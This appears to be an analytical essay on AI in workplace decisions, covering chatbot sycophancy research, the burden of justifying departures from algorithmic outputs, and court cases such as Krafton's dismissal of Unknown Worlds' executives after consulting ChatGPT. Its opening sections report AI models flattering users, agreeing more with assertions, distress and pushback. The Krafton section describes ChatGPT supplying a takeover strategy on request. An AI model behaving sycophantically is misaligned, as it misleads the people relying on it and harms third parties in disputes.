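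An AI can question someone thoroughly and still adopt their view of a dispute. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation with simulated clients, includes a dispute over performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 drew out 95% of the relevant facts but then followed the client's preferred theory, that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. It scored zero on resolving the legal issues. The British law firm Lewis Silkin also warns that AI often gives employees an overly optimistic view of their prospects.

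*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) separated wording from content by turning each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions into matching assertions. "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?", for example, became the claim that it is. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to both kinds, and AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose further when the user stated the claim as a belief, and further still when the user stated it as a conviction. On this evidence, a manager who types "I am convinced that this employee is coasting" will get a more agreeable reply than one who asks whether the employee is, though neither has supplied any facts about the employee's work.

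Emotion has a similar effect. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models the same situations in eight wordings. Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often made the models more likely to agree with the user. The models were fairly old and small, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

### Asking until an answer suits

Suppose a neutrally worded question yields an answer favourable to the asker 30% of the time, and that each try is independent. The chance that all five of five tries are unfavourable is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so someone who asks five times has about an 83% chance of getting at least one favourable answer to quote.

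How much a colleague should trust a chatbot answer that supports the asker depends on how many other answers the asker discarded. Suppose the chatbot gives a supportive answer 80% of the time when the asker is right and 30% of the time when the asker is wrong, and the colleague starts out undecided. If the asker tried only once, a supportive answer should raise the colleague's confidence that the asker is right from 50% to about 73%. If the asker tried five times and would have quoted any supportive answer, it should raise that confidence only to about 55%, because an asker who is wrong would usually get at least one supportive answer in five tries.

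People can steer an AI toward the answer they want without being dishonest. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes interviews and tasks with 20 users of Microsoft's Copilot. The users felt that a different phrasing would bring a different answer, and they frequently blamed their own prompts when Copilot did not return what they were looking for. Someone who thinks this way will take an unwelcome answer as a sign that they worded the question badly, rephrase it in good faith, and stop when they get an answer they like.

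But real tries are not fully independent. Klem and Peters put each conflict to each consumer app in three fresh conversations. In 91.4% of cases, the chatbot cleared both sides either all three times or not at all. If every conflict had carried the same risk and the tries had been independent, only about a third would have matched. The result evidently depends much more on the case than on luck. If a chatbot always favoured the asker on 30% of questions and never on the rest, five identical tries would succeed no more often than one. Five such tries should therefore succeed between 30% and 83% of the time. Luck matters more in longer replies. All three conversations matched on whether the reply softened its criticism in only 66.5% of cases.

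But few people who dislike an answer repeat the question word for word. They add details in their own favour or object to the answer, so each try builds on the last. This could push their chance of success above 83%. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations and found sycophancy in 18% of those where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Some of that gap may come from the subject matter, since users pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude was already unusually sycophantic. Starting a new conversation may not help if the chatbot remembers its user, because *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier context about a user can make a model more agreeable.

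### Two runs that agree

An executive might answer that ChatGPT gave the same advice twice. This adds little, because two runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express the overlap as an effective number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero for independent runs and one for runs that always fail together. For ten copies of a small Llama model answering factual questions, ρ was about 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, two runs are equivalent to about 1.2. Using different models helps only partly, since the correlation across four model families was about 0.40, which makes two different models equivalent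 to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

The questions in that study centred on popular misconceptions, which models may well have learned from the same texts, so the overlap could be smaller in accounting. Larger models are not obviously better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation would appear even among independent forecasters, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly notes that models which succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree a lot without depending on one another. The right discount is therefore uncertain.

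Repeating a question to an AI in a workplace adds little support for the first answer, because the second run usually gets the same prompt. If an executive forgets to mention the company's policy of expensing small purchases, the answers will ignore that policy no matter how many times the executive asks or how many models they use. One objection from the accountant who knows the policy outweighs all of those answers. Disagreement between runs is more useful than agreement, because if a neutral rewording reverses the answer, the first answer was weak support.

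### Better models and a jointly written prompt

The executive's defenders can reasonably reply that developers now train models against sycophancy and that two people in a dispute can write the prompt together.

The training seems to work. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-4o far more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic studied how users push back, built training scenarios from those patterns, and found half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 on questions about relationships. The test was demanding because the new model had to continue real conversations in which older ones had already given in. But Anthropic changed other things between the two models and can't say how much the new training contributed. Anthropic also describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, the version that Klem and Peters tested,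 though it adds a qualification about "wet blanket" responses. Such responses wouldn't solve the problem, because a chatbot that discourages everyone is as uninformative as one that encourages everyone.

Klem and Peters give some reason for caution about such results. They found that ChatGPT cleared both sides more than twice as often in the consumer app, which executives use, as through the developer interface, where researchers have run nearly all their tests of sycophancy. The chatbots in that study date from spring 2026, so the rates in current ones may well be lower. But two of the problems would remain even if a model had no sycophancy. It would still answer the question it received, using whatever facts the asker chose to include, and the asker could still discard the answer.

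A jointly written prompt deals with those problems more directly. If both people state their case and agree beforehand to accept the first answer, neither can frame the question alone or seek a better answer. None of the experiments above tested this on colleagues in a dispute, but several tested something similar. Dubois and colleagues had a model turn the user's assertion into a question before answering, which reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Huang and colleagues found that asking for an independent judgement tended to reduce agreement with the user. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputes over how bets on the website Polymarket should pay out. Advanced models that worked from controlled public information, rather than one party's account, gave stable verdicts that closely matched the actual rulings.

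Unlike those bets, which were about public events, a workplace dispute is often about who said what in a meeting. If the executive and the accountant can't agree on that, an honest joint prompt has to contain both versions, and the model can only work out what follows from each. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) studied a more modest role. Its AI mediator sees what each side of a simulated buyer-seller dispute cares about most and helps them trade concessions, which does not require deciding who is right.

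Differences in rank are a harder problem, because an accountant who fears losing their job may not insist that the prompt include the sentence "the executive has not read the contract". If the boss drafts the prompt and the accountant only approves it, it still gives the boss's account. A joint prompt therefore works best between people of similar standing, or when someone outside the reporting line writes it. Showing the accountant the prompt afterwards is easier to arrange but is a weaker safeguard.

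### Scores that nobody can reword

A hospital's software calculates a risk score from the patient's measurements, so a nurse can't change the score by rewording a question. The same measurements normally produce the same score each time. In this respect, an institutional score depends much less on the person citing it than a chatbot's answer does. Its bias comes from choices someone made before the dispute began, such as which outcome to predict, which past cases to learn from, and how high a score must be to raise an alarm.

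Those choices can decide an individual case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research in which equally accurate models gave conflicting predictions about the same person. An employee with a poor score might have had a good one if the company had bought a rival product of the same quality. The company probably didn't choose the product with that employee in mind, so the employee has less reason to suspect a manager of picking it to get that result. But the error is also harder to escape, because other organisations that use the same scoring rule will repeat it.

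A score also loses independence if a manager supplies the inputs. A performance score that depends on a manager's rating of an employee's "attitude" is no more independent of that manager than a chatbot's reply to the manager's loaded question.

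## The burden of justification under algorithmic management

An employee who thinks an AI-generated score is wrong can object to it, but they usually have to explain why, while an employee who accepts the score doesn't have to explain anything. This duty to give reasons is the burden of justification. It can fall on the person who departs from an AI output or on the person who relies on it. When it falls only on the person who departs from the output, a recommendation can have the effect of an order.

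In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed a recruiting director whose team starts discussions from the AI's recommendation and usually accepts it. Anyone who disagrees has to explain themselves to the others. The director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

Suppose hiring software ranks one candidate first and a team member slightly prefers the second. Supporting the first takes no argument, and if that person does badly in the job, the team followed its usual process. To support the second, the team member has to find reasons, persuade colleagues and risk becoming known for a bad hire. Most people with only a slight preference will not object, so the software in effect chooses most of the new staff, although everyone on the team remains free to disagree. Before the software, someone had to make a case for every candidate,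 and the ranking removes that requirement only for the candidate it places first.

### A survey of 6,000 managers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly automate managers' tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about it for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three quarters of the American managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses listed in the survey, which included setting schedules, tracking location and sanctioning poor performance.

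The OECD's 90% figure for American firms includes software that only collects data about workers, and many of the tools contain no AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many firms use AI to give orders. Tools that evaluate workers are also rarer outside the United States. In the four European countries, 35% of firms had them, while 69% had tools that instruct workers. But even a simple rule that fills in next week's rota shifts the burden of justification, because an employee who wants a change has to argue for it. Eurofound's *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (2026), a literature review from an EU agency, includes rule-based programs because they too have significant implications for working conditions.

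About 60% of the managers said the tools had improved their decisions, which they attributed to more information, greater speed and more autonomy. But nearly two thirds of those using the tools had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. If managers can't follow it, their subordinates will struggle to explain why an output is wrong. The survey did not include subordinates. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, calls the same adoption rates alarming and the protections for workers inadequate.

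### Recommending as a form of control

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) lists recommending among six ways employers use algorithms to control workers, even though a recommendation sounds optional. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. The six support one another, since the software may record that a worker ignored a recommendation.

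One of the reviewed studies took place at a telecommunications company, where a machine-learning model gave salespeople recommendations without showing the reasons. The salespeople depended on commission and often disagreed with the model about which customers to pursue, so they only pretended to comply. The company eventually fired many of them. The salespeople who treated the recommendations as advice had misjudged how free they were to ignore them, whatever the company called the model's outputs.

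Some recommendations deserve to be followed, though. Kellogg and colleagues also describe Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in crisis with volunteer counsellors. Its software calculated that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than the word "suicide" to predict that a texter needed emergency help. It moved such messages to the front of the queue, which helped cut the wait for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. A volunteer who insisted on choosing the next message by intuition would probably have left some of those people waiting longer.

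Later research suggests that the software does not simply replace the boss. *Algorithmic Management* reports the sociologist Alex Wood's view that most systems depend on human managers' input and that highly automated ones, such as ride-hailing apps, are rare. Cheon and Erickson's *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Amazon's warehouses, where workers face a manager and an algorithm acting together. Managers there look into the context behind the numbers and so keep some power of their own.

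Workers can lose power even when nobody wants more control. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2025) studied a conventional workplace whose managers were not aiming at surveillance, yet the system still centralised knowledge and disempowered the workers. There is little research, however, on who holds the power to decide. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and work design and found that only 14 dealt directly with that question.

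### Sixteen workers and three roles for AI

The study by Lee and colleagues is one of the few to examine the question across different kinds of work. They interviewed 16 people in the United States at their workplaces, for about an hour and a half each, and had them demonstrate the system they used. Six were physicians, five worked in banking, and five had jobs in which AI scheduled work, allocated resources or guided decisions such as hiring. For each system, they asked who issued the decision, who could influence it, who had to explain it, and who suffered when it went wrong. They identified three roles.

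| Role of the AI | Who decides | Who answers for the result | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The clinician | The clinician | Warnings about when the output may be unreliable |
| Arbiter (finance) | The software | The bank worker, to the customer | Reasons and alternatives to pass on to the customer |
| Manager (scheduling, hiring and similar work) | The software, unless someone justifies an exception | The worker who complies or departs | The criteria, and a way to challenge repeated patterns |

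The physicians kept the decision and the responsibility for it. Checking and overriding the software was an ordinary part of their job, so they needed no special justification for disagreeing with it. One radiologist wanted the software to flag when poor scan quality limited its search for a bleed. The same radiologist complained that the software gave experts and trainees the same explanations, although an expert wants a quick signal and a trainee needs the reasoning.

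The bank workers no longer decided who got a loan, but they still had to explain the software's decisions to customers. One loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could offer little more than an apology. Two branch managers said that, in their experience, the software assessed bankruptcies caused by medical events or natural disasters without enough context. They had few ways to add that context or change the result. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations in which a worker answers for an outcome that an AI system in effect decided.

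The asymmetry differs from the recruiting team's burden of justification. Members of that team could choose another candidate if they were willing to argue for one, whereas the bank workers had to give reasons for a decision that they had not made, could not inspect and could seldom change. Branch managers were in the same position as their staff.

Supervisors elsewhere report something similar. Lee and colleagues cite *Caught in the Loop* (2026), in which Özdemir, Alizadeh, Benlian and Wiener found that frontline supervisors take the blame for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. Three of those researchers examined 14 workplaces in which supervisors and algorithms jointly direct, evaluate and discipline workers. *A Taxonomy Of Algorithmic Co-Supervision* (2026), their paper on these cases, describes managerial authority as moving from supervisors alone towards various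 mixed arrangements. In such an arrangement, a worker may take a complaint to a supervisor who still has the title but no longer controls the decision.

In the third group, everyone expected the software's output to be followed. A crew member at a chain compared the scheduling system to a new manager and said that someone came once a week to check that staff were following it. Another missed talking with managers and colleagues, because the system had taken over much of the coordination. Losing these conversations also makes it harder to object, since an employee who once asked a manager in passing to swap two tasks now has to explain why the system's plan is wrong. In workshops for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), participants similarly feared that AI stand-ins for managers would reduce informal contact.

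Sixteen interviews can show that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are. Lee and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, and they interviewed no customers, patients or executives. They acknowledge that each role corresponds mainly to one industry, so the bank workers' difficulties might come from banking rather than from having an AI as arbiter. They also counted a system that makes recommendations as a "manager" only if the organisation expected people to follow it and required them to justify departures, so everyone in this group had to justify departures by definition. The useful evidence is that ordinary hiring and marketing software met the definition.

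### Why workers need to contest patterns

One crew member complained about a pattern rather than a single assignment. Three people started at 4:30 in the morning, and the same one was "always, always at the bar." The crew member guessed that the system was rewarding speed or skill but had no way to find out.

An explanation of a single output would not have helped much. If the system assigned the three at random, each would have a one in three chance of getting the bar on a given morning, so nobody could tell from one morning whether the assignments were random. The chance that the same person would get it ten mornings in a row is (1/3)⁹, or about 1 in 20,000, so a run that long would be strong evidence that they were not.

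The pattern would still not show that the system was unfair, because worker A may be the fastest at the bar. To judge fairness, the other workers would need to know the system's criteria and the data it holds about them. The pattern might also sustain itself, because if only worker A practises at the bar, worker A will stay the fastest and the system's records will keep supporting the same assignment. Lee and colleagues conclude that such workers need to see allocation rules and patterns over time, and to be able to challenge them collectively. If employees could appeal only one shift at a time, each would have to argue from a single assignment, which is the least informative evidence.

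### When it is rational to follow an output you doubt

People who follow a wrong output may be showing automation bias, but they may also have worked out how disagreeing could hurt them. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

A worker believes that an AI output is wrong with probability *p*. Overriding an output that was correct costs the worker *L*, perhaps through a reprimand or a lost bonus. Following an output that was wrong costs *aL*, where *a* is below 1 if the worker can partly blame the system. Explaining an override costs *c* in time and discomfort, whether or not the override was right. Overriding pays when

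*p* × *aL* > (1 − *p*) × *L* + *c*

which is the same as

*p* > (1 + *c*/*L*) ÷ (1 + *a*)

| Blame for following a wrong output (*a*) | Cost of explaining (*c*) | Override only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.05*L* | 52.5% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.05*L* | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.3*L* | 100% (never override) |

When both mistakes bring equal blame and explaining an override takes no effort, the worker should override any output that is more likely wrong than right. If following a wrong output brings only a quarter of the blame for a wrong override, and explaining an override takes a little effort, the worker needs to be 84% sure that the output is wrong before overriding it. Suppose the penalty for a wrong override, *L*, is $1,000 and explaining any override costs the worker the equivalent of $50. A worker who is 70% sure that the output is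 wrong can expect to lose $175 by following it and $350 by overriding it, and so follows it without trusting the machine too much. If any wrong result costs the firm $10,000, the firm can expect to lose $7,000 when the worker follows the output and $3,000 when the worker overrides it.

Most of the threshold's rise from 50% to 84% comes from the unequal blame. Abolishing the paperwork for overrides but leaving the blame unequal would lower the threshold only to 80%, whereas evening out the blame and keeping the paperwork would lower it to 52.5%. The effort of explaining an override matters more when little is at stake, because half an hour of argument is a lot of work to correct a trivial error. In the last row of the table, the worker follows even an output that is certainly wrong.

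The model also suggests why workers might stop checking. If a check rarely makes workers more than 84% sure, it will rarely change what they do, so they have little reason to check. This would look just like automation bias to an investigator, but warning workers about bias would change neither *a* nor *c*. Espinal Maya describes an economic model of a related problem, in which people who no longer make decisions have less incentive to develop their judgement. An employer who anticipates this may keep a decision with a person even though the AI performs better.

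Real workers don't calculate like this, and the interviews give no values for *a* or *c*. The interviews are good evidence that having to explain a departure burdens workers in some workplaces, but weaker evidence about how employers divide the blame for errors. The incentives can also favor overriding. If an employer punished blind reliance twice as heavily as a mistaken override and asked for no explanations, workers should override whenever they think the output has more than a 33% chance of being wrong. The model doesn't apply to the bank workers who had no real power to override.

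### The managers' case for compliance

A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that some people ignore the system and do their own thing, but "it breaks everything for everyone else." Suppose scheduling software sends a truck to a loading dock at ten o'clock and tells the packers to finish that load first. A packer might find a sequence that is quicker for their own station but leaves the truck waiting and the next dock idle. Because everyone else has planned around the schedule, even a mediocre schedule may work better than several clever departures from it. Lee and colleagues found that managers could see these effects on the wider workflow, whereas workers mainly saw their own assignments.

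This argument fits into the model. Suppose every override disrupts other people's work and that this costs the firm a fraction *d* of what a wrong result would. From the firm's point of view, a worker should then override only if *p* exceeds (1 + *d*) ÷ 2. If *d* is 0.4, the right threshold is 70%. For disruption alone to justify a threshold of 84%, it would have to cost about two thirds as much as a wrong result. That is believable on a loading dock, where one late pallet can hold up a whole truck, but hard to believe of a recruiting team, where choosing the second candidate upsets nobody's schedule.

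Employers also have a reason to want explanations even when departures disrupt nothing. Requiring a reason discourages hunches more than good objections, because an employee with a relevant document can quickly produce it, while one with only a hunch has nothing to show. Unequal blame, by contrast, makes even an employee with strong evidence hesitate, because the evidence might still turn out to be misleading. The OECD adds that workers may also benefit if algorithmic management makes decisions more consistent and objective. But among the managers it surveyed, Americans commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

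The managers' argument is strongest where jobs depend closely on one another, and it applies mainly to unannounced departures from the software's plan. If the packer can report the change and the software can replan, much of the disruption disappears. The remaining burden of justification should be roughly proportionate to the trouble a departure causes.

### Workarounds and their side effects

Workers don't always follow the official rule. The crew member who wondered about the bar told Lee and colleagues that staff followed the system for a while after an inspector nagged them, then went back to doing what they liked. Kellogg and colleagues use the word "algoactivism" for a wider range of resistance, from individual tricks to organising and legal action.

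*The Algorithm's Middlemen* gives the fullest account of how supervisors do this, drawing on interviews with 26 middle managers at Amazon's warehouses in Poland between 2018 and 2025. Almost all of them privately doubted the company's forecasting systems. One said that when it rained for weeks in Germany in summer, everyone in the warehouse knew that orders would rise and that they should arrange overtime and agency workers, though the central forecasts missed the rise. Some managers kept their own spreadsheets and quietly adjusted leave and overtime to fit their own predictions.

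One warehouse manager put the forecasts' error rate at up to 40% or 50% and said the corrections stayed secret because working around a forecast was easier than "wasting energy discussing and proving something isn't right." In the model's terms, the manager overrode the forecasts and avoided *c*. Another manager who asked two or three questions at a meeting with other sites was reprimanded for it the next day. A third said that treating workers' cases individually took too much extra work and explaining to keep up.

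Secret corrections make the system look better than it is. If a forecast calls for too few workers and a manager quietly arranges overtime, the orders go out on time and headquarters sees no failure. A low number of recorded overrides is therefore poor evidence that an AI system works well, because the outputs may have been right, or employees may have been afraid to object or have corrected the outputs without telling anyone. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* also argues that these small acts of defiance end up stabilising the system the managers were resisting.

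These managers may be unusually critical. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, which they acknowledge can attract frustrated people, although they also looked for accounts that didn't fit the pattern. They present the Polish warehouses as an extreme case, with weak unions and few formal ways to contest a metric. Employees who can object safely have less reason to hide what they do.

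Companies can also respond to resistance. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers of digital labour platforms about how food and grocery delivery workers resist the software. The platforms kept adapting to the workers' tactics, and the researchers concluded that this may leave workers less and less room to interpret the rules in their own way. The Polish managers' private spreadsheets are harder for a company to detect and shut down, but because they are hidden, nobody at headquarters can use them to improve the forecasts.

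## Who is responsible when a manager follows a chatbot

In most of the workplaces described so far, employees had to explain why they disagreed with an AI output. When a dismissal or a pay decision goes wrong, the manager has to do the explaining, and some managers will answer that an AI recommended it. As an argument, the excuse has three premises:

- An AI recommended the decision.
- The AI is a competent source on the question.
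- Someone who follows a competent source is not responsible for the decision.
- Therefore, the manager is not responsible for the decision.

A record of the conversation can usually show whether the AI recommended the decision, and Walton's questions test whether the AI was competent. The premise that following a competent source removes responsibility is weak, because good advice can excuse a mistake without making the decision the adviser's. Suppose a manager who is dismissing an employee asks the company's lawyer how much notice to give. The lawyer says two weeks, but the contract requires four. The manager asked the right person and deserves little blame for the error, but the manager still dismissed the employee, and the company still owes two more weeks' pay.

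The AI's developer may also be responsible for bad advice, but that need not reduce the manager's responsibility, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. If two people steal a piano together, each is fully responsible for the theft.

A better defence is that some AI systems are right more often than managers, so blaming managers who follow them would teach managers to ignore good advice. That is a reason to judge managers by what they could have known at the time rather than by the outcome, but not a reason to stop asking them for an explanation. In the previous section's model of overrides, a worker who escaped all blame for following a wrong output (*a* = 0) would never gain by overriding one, however obvious the error. Managers would be in the same position if following an AI always excused them.

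### Reliance, pretext and shifted blame

A manager relies on an AI honestly if the manager has not yet decided, the AI has the relevant facts, and a different answer could have led to a different decision. If the manager would have dismissed an employee whatever the AI answered, citing the answer is a pretext.

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), by the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, describes a related manoeuvre. Someone with power over a decision obscures their responsibility for the result by handing the decision to a process and crediting that process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. For example, a manager who chose a ranking system and could have overruled it launders agency by telling an employee that "the system is objective, and it ranked you last". This doesn't require a pretext, because the manager may really have followed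 the ranking, and a manager can also use a pretext without laundering agency if they never mention the AI.

People can also be blamed for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Workers are exposed to this when they must answer for decisions they have no authority to change (an accountability-authority asymmetry), like the bank workers who had to explain loan refusals.

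### How many managers consult a chatbot

Gilman's figure of around 60% matches a 2025 survey of 1,342 American managers by the job-advice website ResumeBuilder, and probably comes from it. Of the managers who relied on AI for decisions about their staff, 78% used it for pay rises, 77% for promotions and 64% for dismissals. More than one in five of these managers often let it make the final decision without human input. If the sample were representative, nearly four in ten American managers would have used AI in deciding whom to dismiss.

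The survey is weak support for a number that large. ResumeBuilder benefits from findings that worry job seekers, and nobody checked the managers' answers against what they had done. Using AI for a dismissal could also mean anything from asking whom to dismiss to tidying up the letter. The anonymous accounts that Futurism published in June 2026 are even weaker evidence of how common the practice is, because people with a grievance are the most likely to come forward and the managers don't get to reply. Court records cover far fewer managers, but courts test each account against documents and through cross-examination.

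### Krafton's takeover plan

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million if the studio's revenue passed a threshold. The contract left the two founders and Ted Gill, who ran the studio, in control of its operations as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for specified causes such as intentional dishonesty. Will (2026), the judge in the later lawsuit, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, reconstructed what happened from internal messages and testimony.

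By May 2025, Krafton's forecasts showed that releasing *Subnautica 2* in August would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. The chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the contract was a bad deal and feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June, Krafton's head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned Kim that dismissing the three executives for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and got the answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

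The contract's figures support both. Krafton owed $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above the threshold, and an executive's departure reduced the revenue that counted by only $1 million. Even if that reduction applied to dismissals, removing all three executives would have saved Krafton about $9.4 million, or 5% of the forecast payment. But it would also have ended their control of the studio, including the release date, on which most of the payment depended.

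Kim kept asking ChatGPT for advice and, at its suggestion, set up a task force called "Project X" to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also wrote a strategy in case there was no deal, advising Krafton to stress game quality and fans' trust, secure the rights to publish the game, prepare material for a legal defence, and combine pressure with incentives. Will found that Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. It blocked the studio from publishing on Steam, the largest online store for PC games. It also posted a message to fans falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again. When talks stalled, a senior colleague wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July, Krafton dismissed all three executives, and the only reason it gave was that they intended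 to release the game prematurely.

During the lawsuit, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the executives had concealed how little the founders now worked and that all three had downloaded company data. Will found that these new justifications were pretexts. Krafton had long known and accepted that the founders had smaller roles, and the executives had downloaded the data to protect the studio's work during the takeover. In March 2026 the court reinstated Gill with full authority over the studio but did not reinstate the founders. It also extended the earnout period to make up for the time Gill had lost. The parties later settled. Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that Gill stepped down again under the agreement and that the game's developers will receive larger bonuses.

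Kim's use of ChatGPT doesn't look like honest reliance. Park and ChatGPT gave the same unwelcome answer about the earnout, and Kim kept looking for a way around it. ChatGPT also supplied methods more than reasons. Some Krafton executives had already called the game unready at a meeting in late May, although Krafton's creative director favoured releasing it that year. One employee suspected colleagues of inventing excuses not to pay.

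The case isn't a good example of agency laundering either, because Krafton did not present the dismissals as a neutral AI's recommendation. It based its defence on the executives' conduct, so the court did not have to decide whether "ChatGPT recommended it" could excuse a breach of contract.

### Autofit and the sentence about pay

Autofit, a Texas company that sells car parts, tried to blame ChatGPT. Federal law protects employees who discuss their pay with one another. In autumn 2024 a new employee, Daniela Melendez, told a colleague that she earned $22 an hour. The colleague had never earned that much in nine years at the company and went to the office to ask for a raise. Autofit dismissed Melendez about three weeks after she started. Esperanza Guevara, the administrative assistant who told Melendez of the dismissal, said that someone else had filled the position and that Melendez's performance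 had been good.

When Melendez applied for unemployment benefits, Guevara wrote Autofit's reply to the state agency. It listed several reasons for the dismissal, including that Melendez had "shared pay details with colleagues," which was an unlawful reason to dismiss her.

Melendez took the case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the protection. In *Autofit Inc*, administrative law judge Steckler (2026) describes how the company's account of that sentence changed. In a sworn statement in July 2025, Guevara said it referred to other people's sales commissions. At the hearing in March 2026, she testified that she had typed something about stolen sales and "sensitive information" into ChatGPT, which reworded the reply to sound professional, and that she had pasted the result into the form without reading it properly. She had kept no record of the exchange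 and had told nobody about it until she was preparing to testify. Autofit argued that the reply was unreliable because its writer had not made the decision, had relied on second-hand information and had used ChatGPT.

Steckler did not believe that ChatGPT had added pay without Guevara's help, and asked why it had not chosen another kind of sensitive information, such as trade secrets. But chatbots do invent details, and pay is an obvious one in a personnel matter. Suppose ChatGPT would turn "sensitive information" into pay one time in five. The reply would then be about five times as likely to mention pay if Guevara had typed it in. That is decent evidence that she did, but her version could still be true.

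Steckler also argued that Guevara could have read the text, seen that it was inaccurate and removed the sentence. That argument holds no matter who thought of the phrase. Autofit could not disown the reply either, because its chief financial officer had told Guevara to write it, and Steckler found that she had acted as the company's agent. The law firm Parsons Behle concludes that using AI does not free a company from its legal obligations.

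Steckler found that Autofit had dismissed Melendez for discussing pay, and ordered the company to offer her the job back with back pay. Besides the ChatGPT testimony, the finding rested on Autofit's changing reasons and on the fact that the executive who ordered the dismissal never testified about why. The case may still be open, since the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions* lists it as awaiting a Board decision. An NLRB judge's decision becomes binding precedent only if the Board adopts it on review.

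Guevara's position resembles a moral crumple zone, because Autofit pointed to an assistant's carelessness to escape the consequences of an executive's decision. But Elish's operators are blamed for a machine they could barely control, whereas Guevara had complete control over what she pasted into the form. Autofit also tried to put some of the blame on ChatGPT. "Agency laundering" fits less well, because it involves presenting a process as trustworthy, and Autofit argued that ChatGPT's text was not. Autofit's argument was closer to ordinary scapegoating of both Guevara and the chatbot.

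### The dismissal at Andon Market

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave and fail, runs a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. In August 2026, Andon Labs announced what it believed was the first case of an AI boss firing a human employee.

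The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's own policy required a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But Luna lost track of the policy. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action on the employee's contract. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. One of the remaining employees confirmed the dismissal in Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*.

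MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. If this brief, second-hand report is right, the guidance may have led Luna towards the harsher answer.

Andon Labs made the decision to dismiss the employee. It was the legal employer, it chose when to raise the question, and it could have rejected the AI's recommendation. This is true even if the dismissal was fair, which it may well have been. The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

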